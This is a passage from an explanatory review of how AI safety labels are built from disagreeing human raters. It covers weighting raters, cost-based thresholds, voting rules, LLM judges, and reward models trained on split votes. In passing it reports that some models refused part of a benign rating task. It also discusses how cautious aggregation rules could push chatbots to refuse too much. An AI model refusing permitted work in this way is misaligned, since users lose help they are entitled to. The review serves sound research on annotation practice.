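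The method then labels the jokes safe with near certainty, even though three of the ten raters consider them harmful. It also gives the believers' unsafe votes less weight on replies about fraud or violence, where the believers were as careful as everyone else. If the pool had seven believers and three other people, the method would label the jokes unsafe with the same near certainty. The result depends on whom the team recruited, though it appears to measure the raters' competence.

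A team can make this worse by removing the raters with the highest error rates. *DAiSEE* reports its labels after removing "bad annotators", which may be reasonable when raters are judging whether someone in a video looks bored. In the example above, the same step would remove all three believers. Aroyo and Welty's check would keep them, because the three consistently agree with one another.

### Letting the cost of mistakes set the threshold

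Majority vote has no special claim to be the right rule when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose an item either is or isn't harmful, and the developer estimates the probability of harm as q. Labelling the item unsafe has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_wrong-refusal, because the label is wrong only if the item is harmless. Labelling it safe has an expected cost of q × C_missed-harm. The unsafe label is therefore cheaper when:

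q × C_missed-harm > (1 − q) × C_wrong-refusal

Rearranging gives the threshold:

q > C_wrong-refusal / (C_wrong-refusal + C_missed-harm)

If a missed harm and a wrong refusal are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed harm is four times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2.

Even for a factual question, such as whether a recipe for a poison would work, q can differ from the share of raters who voted "unsafe", because it also depends on how often raters err and how common harmful replies are. Suppose each rater flags 80% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones, and one of three raters flags a reply. If 10% of all replies are harmful, this one has about a 7% chance of being harmful. If a third are harmful, as might happen in red-teaming, the chance is about 26%. With a threshold of 0.2, the reply should be labeled unsafe in the second case but not in the first.

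The share is even less like a probability when the dispute is about values. If 30% of raters consider a joke about a religion harmful, this doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that the joke is harmful. All the raters understood the joke. Asking a thousand more people would give a better estimate of how many object, but it wouldn't settle who is right.

A developer could still put 30% into the formula, but it would then weigh the harm to people who object to the joke against the loss to people who wanted to hear it, rather than the consequences of two possible mistakes. A threshold of 0.2 would mean that one person's offence counts as much as four people's loss. That may be defensible, but it is a judgment about whose interests matter more, and it can't be derived from estimates of rater accuracy.

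Wanting to avoid harm doesn't determine the threshold either. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer more conservative decision rules when a group's decision could inflict personal harm. But with safety labels, either decision can hurt someone. Refusing to discuss suicide could leave a distressed user without help, and a careless answer could endanger them.

### Voting to find a fact and voting to settle a preference

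Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into a decision, treats these as separate problems. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to each stage of building an AI system, including labelling. What they call epistemic voting has a correct answer, and the best rule is the one most likely to produce it. The best rule therefore depends on how the voters make mistakes.

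Majority vote works well if raters are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If each rater is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time with three raters and 94% with five. But if only 40% of raters would recognise a particular harm, such as an allusion to an obscure stereotype, adding more raters of the same kind lowers the majority's chance of catching it, from 35% with three raters to about 2% with 101. The any-unsafe rule would catch the harm 78% of the time with three raters, but it would also raise more false alarms on other items.

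When people vote to settle a preference, there is no correct answer, so a voting rule has to be judged by whether it treats the voters fairly. One possible standard is anonymity, which requires giving every voter the same influence. Weighting raters by reliability violates it. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is always desirable, because an AI system may affect some people much more than others. That would justify giving more weight to the people a joke targets, but the Dawid-Skene method gave the believers less weight.

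Another standard, proportionality, holds that a group that makes up 30% of the people concerned should influence at least 30% of the decisions. In the example with ten raters, majority vote gives the three believers no influence over the 20 disputed jokes. A proportional rule might let them decide six. If the jokes were all alike, blocking six would look arbitrary, but if they varied, the believers could block the six they found most hurtful.

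Bachmann and colleagues also point out that voting theory offers many rules besides the usual majority or plurality vote. But with only two labels, most of these rules pick the same winner as majority vote. To make use of them, a team would have to collect more detailed answers, such as scores on a scale. It could take the median score, which limits the influence of one extreme rater. Scores of 0, 0 and 4 have a mean of 1.3 but a median of 0. The median would be a poor choice if the person who gave the 4 had noticed something the others missed.

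Some disputes involve both facts and preferences. In the lynching-tree conversation, some of the raters who said "safe" may not have recognised the reference, while others may have recognised it and found the reply harmless. A team could separate these groups by explaining the history and asking everyone to vote again. Raters who changed their votes would be those who had not known the history, and any remaining disagreement would be better evidence of different values.

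Even a fair vote among raters may not show what the public wants. Bachmann and colleagues note that the people with a stake in the labels usually don't do the labelling. A vote among crowdworkers can stand in for a wider vote only if the workers resemble the people the chatbot will affect.

### The rules that published datasets use

Majority vote is the usual rule for combining labels. Of the publications Klie and colleagues examined, 314 involved human labelling or checking, but they found only three datasets that reported using a probabilistic method such as Dawid and Skene's. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* also describes majority vote as the typical way to resolve disagreement about safety.

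*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) also uses a majority of three judges to label its results. The paper tests a way to restore safety that models lost through further training.

The *WildGuard* test set uses majority vote and discards items without two matching labels. This is much less strict than requiring unanimity, because a prompt that two raters called harmful and one called harmless stays in the set as harmful. With three raters and two possible labels, at least two raters always match, so an item can be discarded only if someone gave a third answer, such as "unsure", or no answer.

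Few of these choices reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. *Disentangled Safety Adapters* may be an exception, since it counted tied votes on Aegis 2.0 prompts as unsafe, which makes sense if a missed harm is worse than a wrong refusal. DICES publishes every rater's answers, so developers can choose their own rule. They could test whether a threshold below half would bring the crowd's labels closer to those of Google's stricter experts, and count how many conversations it flagged that the experts considered safe.

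### More items or more raters

A team collecting 1,000 ratings could show 1,000 conversations to one rater each, or 50 conversations to 20 raters each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) examines which choice makes it easier to tell a better model from a worse one. The researchers simulated human ratings that resembled those in real datasets, along with ratings from two models. The better model's ratings followed the same pattern as the human ones, and the worse model's contained added noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest total number of ratings at which the difference between the models was statistically significant.

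The answer depended on the scoring method. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common label matches the humans'. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between the human and model shares for each label. If 60% of people say "unsafe" and 40% say "safe", a model that says "unsafe" 90% of the time and "safe" 10% of the time has perfect accuracy on that item but a total variation of 0.6. The table shows the smallest sufficient budget for each score, at one fixed level of noise.

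| Dataset simulated | Accuracy: ratings needed | Raters per item | Total variation: ratings needed | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Kumar and colleagues' online comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

When models were compared by accuracy, a fixed budget was better spent on rating more items than on adding raters per item. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings, the better model scored higher 86% of the time with one rater for each of 2,500 items, but only 41% of the time with 100 raters for each of 25 items. Larger panels made both models more likely to match the human majority, so the worse model's score caught up. With only 25 items, ties must also have been common.

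The figures for total variation need more caution. A budget of 500 ratings with 80 raters per item covers only about six conversations. That can be enough in a simulation that draws every item's votes from the same distribution, but six real conversations couldn't cover racism, medical advice and violent crime. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked their results by collecting new data, and that they tested only one kind of noise.

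In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), a summary of the research for practitioners, Korn and Welty say that reliable results often require more than ten raters per item. That advice suits teams measuring the range of opinion. For majority-vote accuracy, they recommend more items instead, and the simulations in the table needed only one or two raters per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) used a different test and similarly found that rankings were consistently more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated each of half as many. The study had only three ratings per item, so it couldn't test large panels.

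All these simulations become less favourable once they account for the same people rating many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings with and without tracking who gave them. On one measure of the spread of answers in DICES, tracking raters raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100, the highest number tested. When the models differed less, accuracy required 25,000 ratings if the analysis ignored who gave them, but 50,000 were not enough if it tracked the raters.

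A team that only wants to know which items divide people may need fewer raters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* found that adding raters beyond about 20 did little to improve estimates of how polarised an item is. To save money, a team could show every conversation to three people and add 17 more only where the first three disagree. But the first three would happen to agree on a quarter of the conversations that divide the pool evenly, so the team would miss those.

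## Predicting raters' judgments, and using language models as raters

The rules for combining votes work only on votes that people have cast. Most safety datasets have three to five raters per item, so a developer who wants to know what a particular user or group would think of a conversation usually has no label from them. Several research teams have trained models to predict these missing labels. Many developers now also ask a language model to label the conversation directly.

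### One output per rater, and simulated juries

In 2022, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a single network to predict each rater's labels separately. One part of the network processes the text for all raters, and each rater has a separate output. As Fleisig, Abebe and Klein explain in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), the majority of the predicted labels gives the verdict, and their variance measures uncertainty. If the outputs for five raters split three to two, for example, the system can flag the item as disputed. But the network can predict labels only for raters in its training data, and it needs many labels from each. For Kumar and colleagues' dataset of online comments, it would need about 17,000 outputs, each trained on 20 ratings.

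Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues also proposed in 2022, adds raters' demographics. An evaluator chooses the make-up of a panel, and the system predicts how raters matching that description would vote. It returns the spread of votes and a verdict. The evaluator's choice can decide the outcome. In the lynching-tree conversation from DICES, 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters said "unsafe". If a system predicted those rates correctly, a jury of nine White and three Black raters would cast about five of its 12 votes for "unsafe" on average, while a jury of three White and nine Black raters would cast about seven.

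Fleisig and colleagues object that an evaluator may not know which group a text targets, or may favour jurors likely to share the evaluator's opinion. In their own system, one model identifies the group a text targets. Another predicts how offensive each rater would find the text, on a scale from 0 to 4, using a written description of the rater's demographics and online experiences. The system then selects the predictions for raters who belong to the targeted group.

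The researchers tested this on Kumar and colleagues' comments. With the text alone, predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.88 points on average. Adding either demographics or survey answers reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. Predictions of the targeted group's combined rating improved by 22%.

Some of this improvement may come from the model recognising individual raters, as Orlikowski and colleagues later found with unusual combinations of traits. More than 91% of the distinct combinations of answers belonged to only one person. Adding an identification number to the full description raised the error to 0.74, which seems to count against this explanation, but Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model makes poor use of arbitrary labels.

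The method is also hard to check for comments about small minorities, where it matters most. Each comment had only five raters, so many of these comments would have had no rater from the minority in question. The method is of little use for chatbot requests that don't target anyone.

### Subnetworks for demographic groups

Xu and colleagues argue that a single shared network tends to learn the habits of the largest groups. Their model, DEM-MoE, contains several smaller networks called experts, and a component called a gate chooses two or three of them for each prediction. The gate bases its choice on the text, the individual rater and the rater's demographics. With two experts, the prediction is, in simplified form:

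predicted rating = p₁f₁(x) + p₂f₂(x)

Here x combines the information about the text and the rater, f₁ and f₂ are the two experts' outputs, and p₁ and p₂ are the weights from the gate. The researchers reward the model during training for using its experts differently, so that some may come to specialise in, say, younger raters, but they don't assign an expert to each group.

DEM-MoE predicted ratings of Kumar and colleagues' comments better than five other methods, including jury learning, for every demographic group. On DICES-350, the only dataset of chatbot safety ratings among the five that Xu and colleagues used, it did worse than a language model fine-tuned on the ratings. They attribute this to the weak link between demographics and ratings in DICES, which gives the gate little useful information.

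The test mostly measured predictions for raters who also appeared in the training data. The researchers kept the test conversations out of training, but about 85% of the DICES raters were in both the training and test data. A developer who knows only a new user's age and gender would have much less information to base a prediction on.

### Learning from a person's past ratings

A developer could show a language model how someone has rated other prompts instead of using demographics. Li and colleagues tested this with the 100 people in PluriHarms. They gave models ratings for 100 of the 150 prompts and asked them to predict each person's ratings of the other 50. The ratings they gave were that person's own in some tests and averages across everyone in others.

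They also tested value profiles, which Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2025. A language model reads a person's ratings and lists the values and beliefs that might explain them. The model then predicts new ratings from the list alone.

The score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings. If someone rates three prompts 20, 50 and 90 and the model predicts 30, 80 and 70, the predictions are off by 10, 30 and 20 points. The mean absolute error is 20, or 0.20 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1.

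| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, with the person's own ratings | 0.195 |
| GPT-4.1, with the person's own ratings | 0.196 |
| GPT-4.1, with a value profile of the person | 0.233 |
| GPT-4.1, with average ratings | 0.254 |
| GPT-5, with average ratings | 0.256 |
| GPT-4.1, with no examples | 0.263 |
| WildGuard, probability that the prompt is harmful | 0.364 |
| Random guessing | 0.386 |
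| WildGuard, yes-or-no verdict | 0.403 |

Personal examples reduced GPT-5's error by about six points out of 100, or roughly a quarter. Average ratings barely helped, probably because GPT-4.1 could already estimate a typical person's view. Even the best predictions were off by almost 20 points, so they can't reliably show whether someone would rate a borderline prompt above or below a cutoff. Some of this error may come from people rating inconsistently.

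Some of the improvement may come from learning that a person gives high or low scores in general. The comparison doesn't test for this. A simple test would be to adjust GPT-4.1's ordinary predictions by its average error on each person's 100 example prompts. If that worked about as well, the model would have learned little about what the person finds harmful.

WildGuard's poor result is partly due to the scoring. WildGuard is a classifier, so it tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1, while most PluriHarms prompts are neither plainly harmless nor plainly harmful. If WildGuard gives a prompt a 98% chance of being harmful and a person rates it 60, the error is 0.38, even though both would count as harmful with a cutoff at 50. The result is good evidence that WildGuard can't predict degrees of harm, but weaker evidence that it sorts prompts incorrectly into harmful and harmless.

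Value profiles achieved less than half of the improvement that GPT-4.1 gained from the ratings themselves. A list of beliefs may leave out how someone uses the scale or what they thought of a similar prompt. The tests also differed in that the researchers asked for an explanation with each prediction from a value profile, but not with predictions from example ratings. A practical advantage of a profile is that the person can read and correct it.

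Few developers have 100 ratings from each person. Li and colleagues also tried giving the model fewer, and found that with 10 or 20 examples, it helped to pick the ones most similar to the new prompt. But the system picked them from the person's 100 ratings, and different prompts needed different examples, so this shortens the model's input without much reducing the number of ratings each person has to give. The tests with randomly chosen examples are closer to having only a few ratings from each person, and even in those tests, personal ratings worked better than averages.

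Some models also didn't make every prediction. Claude Opus 4 refused to make about 15% of them, and Qwen3 8B, which had one of the lowest errors at 0.197, completed only 66%. If these models failed mainly on the more harmful prompts, their scores aren't comparable with those of models that made every prediction.

### Inferring the rules behind a rater's labels

Predicted ratings don't explain why people disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, published in May 2026, describes a method that tries to infer each rater's unstated rules from their labels:

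1. A language model helps to draw up a list of concepts relevant to safety, such as a false claim or a chatbot changing the subject.
2. Software marks which concepts appear in each conversation.
3. An algorithm finds a small set of rules that comes close to reproducing one rater's labels.
4. The researchers compare the rules for different raters.

Under each rule, a conversation is unsafe if certain concepts appear together. A conversation that meets no rule counts as safe.

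The researchers first tried the method on language models. They instructed one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules correctly reflected this difference. For five ordinary language models, the rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels. But overall agreement can be much higher than agreement on unsafe answers. For one model, the rules matched 73% of labels on a set of answers about drugs and weapons but identified only 47% of the answers the model had called unsafe.

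The researchers then compared individual DICES-350 raters with the rules inferred from Google's gold labels. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging an offensive remark, and others objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The gold labels treated these examples as safe, but the policy was unclear on both points. Google could settle such disagreements by stating whether deflection is enough. The method can identify what raters react to, but not why.

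To find conversations that a group considers unsafe and the overall majority considers safe, the researchers infer one set of rules from the group's majority labels and another from everyone's. They then set aside the rules that appear in both and count how many of the disputed conversations the group's own rules identify:

share identified = disputed conversations that meet only the group's own rules / all disputed conversations

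Most demographic groups had rules that identified some of these conversations. In a similar comparison between generations, millennials had a rule against kind replies that change the subject after a false claim. The rule applied to a conversation where a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot eventually asked whether he had seen Mount Everest. Most millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

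Some of the rules may be accidents of a small dataset. One rule for college-educated raters combines false claims, coordinated misinformation, a user discussing a possible action and a chatbot refusing to answer. The paper's example is a chatbot recommending tea for a cough, which seems to have little to do with coordinated misinformation. With only 350 conversations and so many possible combinations of concepts, an algorithm can easily find a rule that fits one or two disagreements by chance.

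The share identified can also make the rules look more accurate than they are, because it ignores how often a group's rules would flag conversations that the group considers safe. In DICES, anyone can find the disputed conversations by counting votes, so the rules would be most useful for new conversations that no member of the group has rated. Testing the rules on such conversations would require new ratings. The paper suggests adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's. This would protect groups whose objections are outvoted, but it could only make a filter stricter, since none of the rules can mark a conversation as safe.

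### How far LLM judges agree

An LLM judge is a language model that labels responses in place of people. In 2024, Movva, Koh and Pierson compared such labels with human ratings from DICES. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* cites this study, among others, as evidence that language models disagree with one another less than people do.

In the paper's own results, each pair of the five models still gave different labels to between 10% and 20% of a set of BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons. The paper argues that people would probably disagree more, but BeaverTails' crowdworkers disagreed only about 18% of the time on whether an answer was safe. That figure covers every subject in the dataset, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that these models agree much more often than people do.

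Agreement between model judges depends heavily on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge answers to two kinds of request. The first concerned advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score or choosing whom to hire. The second concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The table shows agreement between the judges in English, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

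| Question about the answer | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a refusal? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95.5% (0.90) |
| Is it safe? | 73.8% (−0.04) | 92.0% (0.60) |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% (0.19) | 90.2% (0.78) |
| Does it include warnings? | 82.2% (0.13) | 80.6% (0.52) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% (0.54) | 77.2% (0.52) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% (0.19) | 53.8% (0.03) |

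The judges agreed on whether advice was safe no more often than chance would predict. Much of the disagreement may come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other five models rated most of it safe. If Haiku had rated all of the advice unsafe and the others had rated all of it safe, pairs of judges would have agreed 67% of the time, not far below the actual 74%. The prompt apparently didn't specify whether a chatbot may give such advice at all, and a developer could fix that with a clearer instruction.

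Agreement was better on violence and crime, but the generating model refused many of these requests. Judges can recognise a refusal from the text, as the human raters of *WildGuard* could.

### Translations and paraphrases

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether each judge gave the same verdict when the answers were translated into French, Arabic, Persian, Hindi and Telugu. Across the six languages, including English, Haiku's safety verdicts on the same advice matched 80% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's matched 87%. In one case Gemini rated an English answer safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, although the English version had no warning either.

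GPT-4o mini rated the safety of advice in answers that it had written itself. Its ratings were perfectly consistent across languages, but only because it gave every answer the same verdict, apparently "safe". This consistency doesn't help a developer find unsafe answers.

Machine translation can change the meaning of an answer, so some of the inconsistency may come from the translations rather than the judges. Gemini's safety verdicts on ten paraphrases of the same advice also matched only 78% of the time. The paraphrases were supposed to have the same meaning, but one endorsed the original conclusion more strongly and another more cautiously. A judge could reasonably consider confident financial advice less safe than the same advice with caveats. A fairer test would compare only the paraphrases that changed formality, order or length.

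### Standing in for raters from other cultures

Even if judges disagree about what is safe in general, they may be able to predict what particular groups of people would say. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* tested this with DICES-990, CREHate and D3CODE. For each item, four models predicted whether most raters in each of up to four broad cultural groups would call it unsafe. The researchers trained two models on human ratings and only prompted the other two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each group.

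They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. A model that labels every item "unsafe" can get a fairly high F1 if many items are unsafe, so they used such a model as a baseline. The other models beat it on DICES-990 and CREHate but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four groups. For two of those groups, every model scored about the same as the baseline or lower.

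The paper concludes that language models can't reliably replace raters from different cultures. That is a sensible reading, though the majority judgments the models had to predict were uncertain. Some groups had only three raters for an item, so a model could correctly predict a group's usual view and still miss the recorded majority. The two prompted models were also small, and larger models might do better.

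A more modest use of a model is to choose which items need a diverse panel. The researchers trained two models to separate 485 culturally sensitive D3CODE comments, which probably only one cultural group would call unsafe, from 485 that every group called safe. The better model scored an F1 of 0.72, only slightly above the 0.67 it would have scored by calling every comment sensitive.

It could still save money. Suppose 11% of a collection is culturally sensitive, as in D3CODE, and the rest is plainly safe. A model with precision and recall of 0.72 on the balanced test would flag about a third of the collection and catch 72% of the sensitive comments. About 24% of the flagged comments would be sensitive, compared with 11% of comments picked at random.

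Real collections also contain plainly unsafe comments, which lowers the benefit. The researchers found that a model trained to spot sensitive comments could also spot plainly unsafe ones, so it would probably flag both. A team would then pay a diverse panel to label many comments that everyone agrees on. To pick out only the disputed comments, a model would also have to separate them from the plainly unsafe ones, which is a different test.

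### Stereotypes in place of raters

A language model given only a rater's demographics has to infer everything else about the rater from its training data, which may contain stereotypes. Fleisig and colleagues described raters' backgrounds in sentences partly so that their model could use its existing associations about the experiences of different groups, though these associations may be either accurate or clichéd.

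Xu and colleagues asked four language models to rate the items in their five datasets as a person with a given demographic profile would. On DICES-350, where ratings run from 1 to 3, the best model had an average error of 0.49, compared with 0.83 for always predicting the overall average. On politeness and on doctor-patient conversations, the same model did worse than that baseline. The comparison doesn't include the models' ratings without a profile, so we can't tell from it whether the demographic information helped. Orlikowski and colleagues' results for new raters suggest that this information may have added little.

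When Xu and colleagues added these artificial ratings to the training data for DEM-MoE, its predictions improved on DICES-350 and on offensiveness. Surprisingly, randomly chosen profiles helped more than profiles chosen to represent different kinds of raters. The model may have benefited mainly from having more examples, not from the perspectives they were supposed to represent.

None of this is direct evidence of stereotyping. On the conversations between doctors and patients, a fine-tuned language model did badly, and worse than a method that used only past ratings. Xu and colleagues suggest stereotyping as a possible reason, but they didn't test that explanation. They also found that the artificial ratings were generally about as accurate for minority groups as for larger ones, with a few exceptions.

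That check can miss stereotyping, because a model can have a low average error without reproducing the differences within a group. In the lynching-tree conversation, 16 of the 23 Black raters said "unsafe". A model that predicted "unsafe" for every Black rater would be right 70% of the time, and no other single answer would do better. But it would make the group look unanimous, when seven of the raters didn't say "unsafe". A better test would compare the spread of predicted ratings within each group with the actual spread, and the predicted gap between groups with the actual gap. If the predicted gap were much wider, the model would be exaggerating how much the groups differ.

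## Training refusals and reward models on disputed labels

To find out whether the way developers handle disputed labels changes a chatbot's behavior, researchers have to train models on the same judgments handled in different ways. Few studies have done this, and most of them measured a reward model's scores or a chatbot's toxicity, not its refusals.

### What a reward model learns from a 60/40 split

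A standard reward model gives each response a score, r, and uses the gap between two scores to predict which response a rater will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If responses A and B have equal reward scores, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If A's score is 2 points higher, it predicts that 88% of raters will choose A.

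Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A and 40 choose B. If the developer keeps all the votes, training minimises this loss, where P is the predicted share for A:

loss = −0.6 log P − 0.4 log(1 − P)

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B. If the developer trains a reward model on all 100 labels, the loss is lowest when P, the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers A, is 0.6. This corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, between the two responses' reward scores. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the loss is −log P, which keeps falling as the gap widens. The training signal is then the same as if all 100 raters had chosen A.

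A reward model learns from many similar pairs, so majority voting does not remove all of the disagreement from its training data. If 60% of the public prefer the more cautious answer in every pair of a certain kind, that answer will win the vote in about 65% of panels of three and 98% of panels of 101. The gaps in reward between the two answers would be about 0.6 and 3.9. Adding raters to each panel would therefore increase the reward model's confidence, although the public is as divided as before.

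Keeping all the votes has a limit too, because a single score doesn't show whether raters are indifferent or divided. If raters think two responses are equally good and pick at random, the votes split evenly and the gap between their scores is 0. The gap is also 0 if half the raters find A appalling and the other half find B appalling. In the first case, a chatbot could give either response without upsetting anyone, but in the second, it would appal half the raters whichever it gave.

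A split among raters also doesn't produce the same split in the chatbot's answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. A setting called β controls how far the chatbot can move from its original behaviour. In theory, a 60/40 split in favour of response A multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving A instead of B by (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β). At a β of 0.1, which Chehbouni and colleagues used in their experiments, the factor is about 58. A chatbot that was equally likely to give either response before training would then choose A about 98% of the time, even though the developer kept every vote.

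### Pooling raters with different aims

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the effects of "hidden context", their term for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the training data, such as a rater's religion or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful response or the less harmful one.

A Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons from raters who disagree provably ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared.

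Suppose a user asks for jokes about a religion's founder and ten raters compare three replies: a joke about the founder, a gentler joke about dull sermons, and a refusal. Six raters like the founder joke best, then the sermon joke, then the refusal. The other four, who are believers, like the sermon joke best, then the refusal, then the founder joke.

| Reply | Preferred to founder joke | Preferred to sermon joke | Preferred to refusal | Average |
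|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder joke | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sermon joke | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The sermon joke gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the founder joke to either alternative. If the developer had not included a refusal, the founder joke would have won 60% to 40%. The result therefore depends partly on which responses the developer chose to compare.

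Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the six pretended to prefer the refusal to the sermon joke, the sermon joke's average would fall to 40% and the founder joke would win. Crowdworkers paid by the task have little reason to do this, but an organised group giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices would steer the chatbot away from the subject, which would greatly harm the few who need the money. Comparisons alone don't contain enough information to correct this in general. Ratings on a scale do if people use the scale in similar ways,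 because a model trained to predict the ratings learns their average.

The Bradley-Terry model works well when disagreement is mostly noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that it ranks responses by their average value to raters if random errors affect every response equally. The model is less suited to a dispute in which believers consistently dislike one kind of response.

Many safety datasets have only two responses per prompt, and for a single pair, Borda count picks the majority's choice. The stranger results require the model to generalise across many prompts, and it is unclear how often that happens in practice.

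### How reward models score disputed pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested reward models on pairs of responses that real raters had disagreed about. They used two datasets of general chatbot conversations, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). After setting aside pairs on which nobody had a strong preference, they found that raters favoured opposite responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

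The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to identify the causes of disagreement, and a pair could have several. Differences in length were the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous requests contributed to about a fifth of disputes in each dataset, and errors in the responses contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

Disputes about safety were common only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. In 16% of its disputes, one response raised a safety objection that the other didn't. For example, one said that physically disciplining a pet is unacceptable, while the other listed acceptable ways to do it. In another 20%, both responses refused, and raters disagreed about which refusal was better.

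Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so it is easy to attribute a disagreement to preferences about length even when a rater chose carelessly.

The reward models hardly distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on which was better, and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. The average gap was 0.86 points when most raters called the pair a tie.

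The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify disputed pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair ranks as more disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed one, where 0.5 is chance. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 when trained on majority labels and 0.438 when trained on every vote. Training on every vote made the model less confident in general, including on pairs where raters agreed, but no better at identifying disputed pairs.

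### Scores that record disagreement

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. Zhang and colleagues' main version predicts a mean and a variance. During training, the difference between two responses' scores determines the expected votes. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one.

A single score per response can't distinguish a pair that most raters consider tied from a pair that divides them. Suppose two responses have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the two responses.

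The model needs graded answers to learn the variance easily. If raters can only choose A or B, two responses with equal means should split them 50/50 whatever the variance, so the model has to infer the variance from patterns across many pairs. An earlier version that ignored ties and strength of preference scored 0.549 at identifying disputes on MultiPref, compared with 0.615 for Zhang and colleagues' version. A different design, which predicts the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These scores are better than chance, but a developer who relied on such a model would still miss many disputed responses.

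Siththaranjan and colleagues used a similar model to make decisions more cautious. They trained reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The models scored one safe and one harmful response to each jailbreak. The cautious versions scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range.

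| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories of score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
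| Categories of score, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model until the researchers used the cautious score, so predicting a range didn't help by itself. The hidden context in this test also came from the instructions rather than the raters' values. Siththaranjan and colleagues found some sign of hidden context within the harmlessness data too. Using their mean-and-variance model, they attributed 23% of the variation in scores to it, compared with 11% in the helpfulness data. Differing ideas of harm could explain this, but so could careless ratings.

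The experiment tested reward models but didn't use them to train a chatbot. Scoring a response by its worst predicted reception resembles the any-unsafe rule, so a chatbot trained this way might refuse too much. The helpfulness test might not reveal this because it didn't focus on harmless requests that look dangerous.

### Five treatments of the same ratings

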